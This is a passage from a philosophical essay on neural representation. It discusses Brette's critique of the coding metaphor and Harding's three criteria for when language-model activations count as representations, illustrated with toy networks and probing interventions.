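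The counts suggest a large gap between what an experimenter can decode and what is related to behaviour, but they don't measure how much information the brain uses. A voxel counts only if its effect is statistically significant, and the second test may be less sensitive than the first. In the second set of scans, for instance, it used only 27 animate objects. Grootswagers and colleagues stress that a missing correlation doesn't make the information irrelevant, since the brain might combine signals over a larger area or use them in another task.

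A positive result also has limits, because some other property, such as how typical an animal looks, could affect both distance and speed. The people in the scanner were also doing a task unrelated to categorising the objects. The researchers therefore conclude only that the information is "suitably formatted" for a decision, meaning that the brain could use it to make one.

### Does the brain decode at all?

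Asking what the brain can decode assumes that it decodes something. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) rejected coding as a basis for theories of brain function, and in *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) answered the commentaries that followed. In the literal sense, decoding a signal means turning it back into the original message. An experimenter does this when working out the angle of a line from a cell's spikes, but the brain doesn't turn its own activity back into angles. A code also needs a reader who already knows what it stands for. If perceiving were reading codes, we would have to explain how that reader perceives, which would require another reader, and so on.

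Brette discusses a test case for definitions of a code. Cells in the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer could estimate running speed from them. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, said that it would not be reasonable to analyze these cells as encoding running speed. They defined a neural code as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity. Brette replied that this definition doesn't explain what is wrong with the heart example.

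Other commentators defended the coding metaphor for what it explains or has helped scientists discover. Gallistel argued that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract one angle from another, so its brain must encode those angles. Brette objected that this attributes the researcher's solution to the animal. Garson pointed out that thinking in codes led Edgar Adrian, a pioneer of recording from nerves, to ask how a nerve's firing relates to a stimulus. Brette answered that other scientists study such relations, for example between air pressure and rain, without mentioning codes. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), written by artificial intelligence researchers, also questions the focus on codes, calling the metaphor an insufficient guide to building systems that learn to reach goals in a changing environment.

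Brette is right that literal decoding is a poor model of what happens downstream. Kriegeskorte and Douglas agree that a model of the brain's own decoder should lead on to movement, not back to the stimulus. The endless series of readers threatens theories that explain understanding or experience by the reading of codes, but not an account of use, which concerns only what the output depends on. Network B computes h3 XOR h4, and its output depends on motion even though no part of it interprets what the two units stand for.

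The heart is a harder case because its rate of firing affects the rest of the body. If a signal only had to make some difference to count as a representation, the heart's firing would qualify. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* sets a stricter standard, which is that what the system does with a state must be sensitive to what the state is about. Unit h3 shows why this standard is needed, because network B depends on the unit but not on the texture it tracks. Likewise, the heart's firing may affect the body without the body using it as a measure of running speed.

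### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns such standards into tests for language models. Machine-learning researchers often call any list of activations a representation. Harding wants to use the word to explain how a model performs a task, and proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding calls these criteria building blocks of a theory, not a complete definition.

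A successful probe shows that the first criterion is met. To test the second, a researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at its task. Leaving the activations otherwise unchanged matters because erasing texture from the layer of network B makes the output worse, but only because it also removes the information about motion. Flipping h3 and h4 together changes only texture and does not affect the output, so texture fails the second criterion.

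Nobody knows in advance how the downstream network reads the property. Harding therefore proposes to treat probes as stand-ins for that network and to require that the intervention reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. Which probes are plausible depends on the downstream network; if it is linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. Harding leaves open how to identify plausible probes in general, so the test, like any intervention, depends on an assumption about how the network encodes the property.

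The third criterion concerns mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if activations can be wrong about a part of speech. Broadly, they are wrong when they lead the downstream network to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. If the explanation is correct, changing the activations to indicate that "waltzes" is a noun should lead BERT to judge the sentence grammatical.

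*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of items, such as facial expressions. One internal variable normally tracks whether two faces match, and the network uses it to compute the answer. When the network wrongly treats two inputs as the same and gives the wrong label, it is natural, according to the paper, to say that the network misrepresents them.

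Whether activations can be wrong in this sense depends on how the network uses them. If a fault sets h1 to "square" for a round object, network A outputs the wrong shape, so h1 has misrepresented it. If a fault sets h2 to "blue" for a red object, network A does nothing differently, and only an observer who reads h2 is misled. If a fault flips h3 in network B, the output is wrong about motion, not texture. The third criterion therefore rules out colour in network A for the same reason as the second.

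*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task, which a general account should avoid.

### Actual or possible use, and by what?

These standards give different answers about colour in network A:

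| What has to be able to read the colour, or actually respond to it | Does h2 qualify? |
|---|---|
| An outside observer | yes |
| A linear readout that someone could attach | yes |
| The output stage, if someone retrained it | yes |
| The next layer, as it is | only if a unit there responds to h2 |
| The output, as it is | no |

If information only has to be usable to count as a representation, the answer depends on which changes to the network we allow. Using h2 would require only a new weight in the output stage. Using the idle unit h5 would require a new connection, and reporting motion from this layer would require at least one more hidden layer. If we allow every such change, any layer that keeps its inputs distinct represents every condition that the input determines, including arbitrary ones. "Could be used" is therefore informative only if we state a limit on the changes, just as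 V-information requires a stated family of readouts.

If information must actually be used to count as a representation, we have to say what uses it. Suppose the next layer of network A contained a unit that copied h2, and the output ignored this copy. Colour would then affect the next layer, which is the kind of evidence that de-Wit and colleagues look for between V1 and V2. But it would not contribute to behaviour, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas require. Both descriptions would be correct, and a researcher could avoid the conflict by naming the receiver and saying that the hidden layer conveys colour to the next layer but not to the output.

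In an explanation of network A's output, information should count as represented only if the output actually uses it. Otherwise, saying that the layer represents colour would wrongly suggest that changing the colour could change the answer. But the output doesn't have to use the information on every input. Suppose a network has the same hidden layer and an extra input that selects either shape or colour. When shape is selected, changing h2 has no effect, although the same weights would pass the colour to the output if colour were selected. On Harding's account, the layer represents colour for the colour task but not for the shape task. An account that isn't relative to a task could say that the layer represents colour in both cases.

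Network A receives no such request, so it doesn't use colour on either account. A language model receives a new request with every prompt, and a property that has no effect on its answer to one question may determine its answer to another. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the intervention with questions about the property before concluding that the model doesn't use it.
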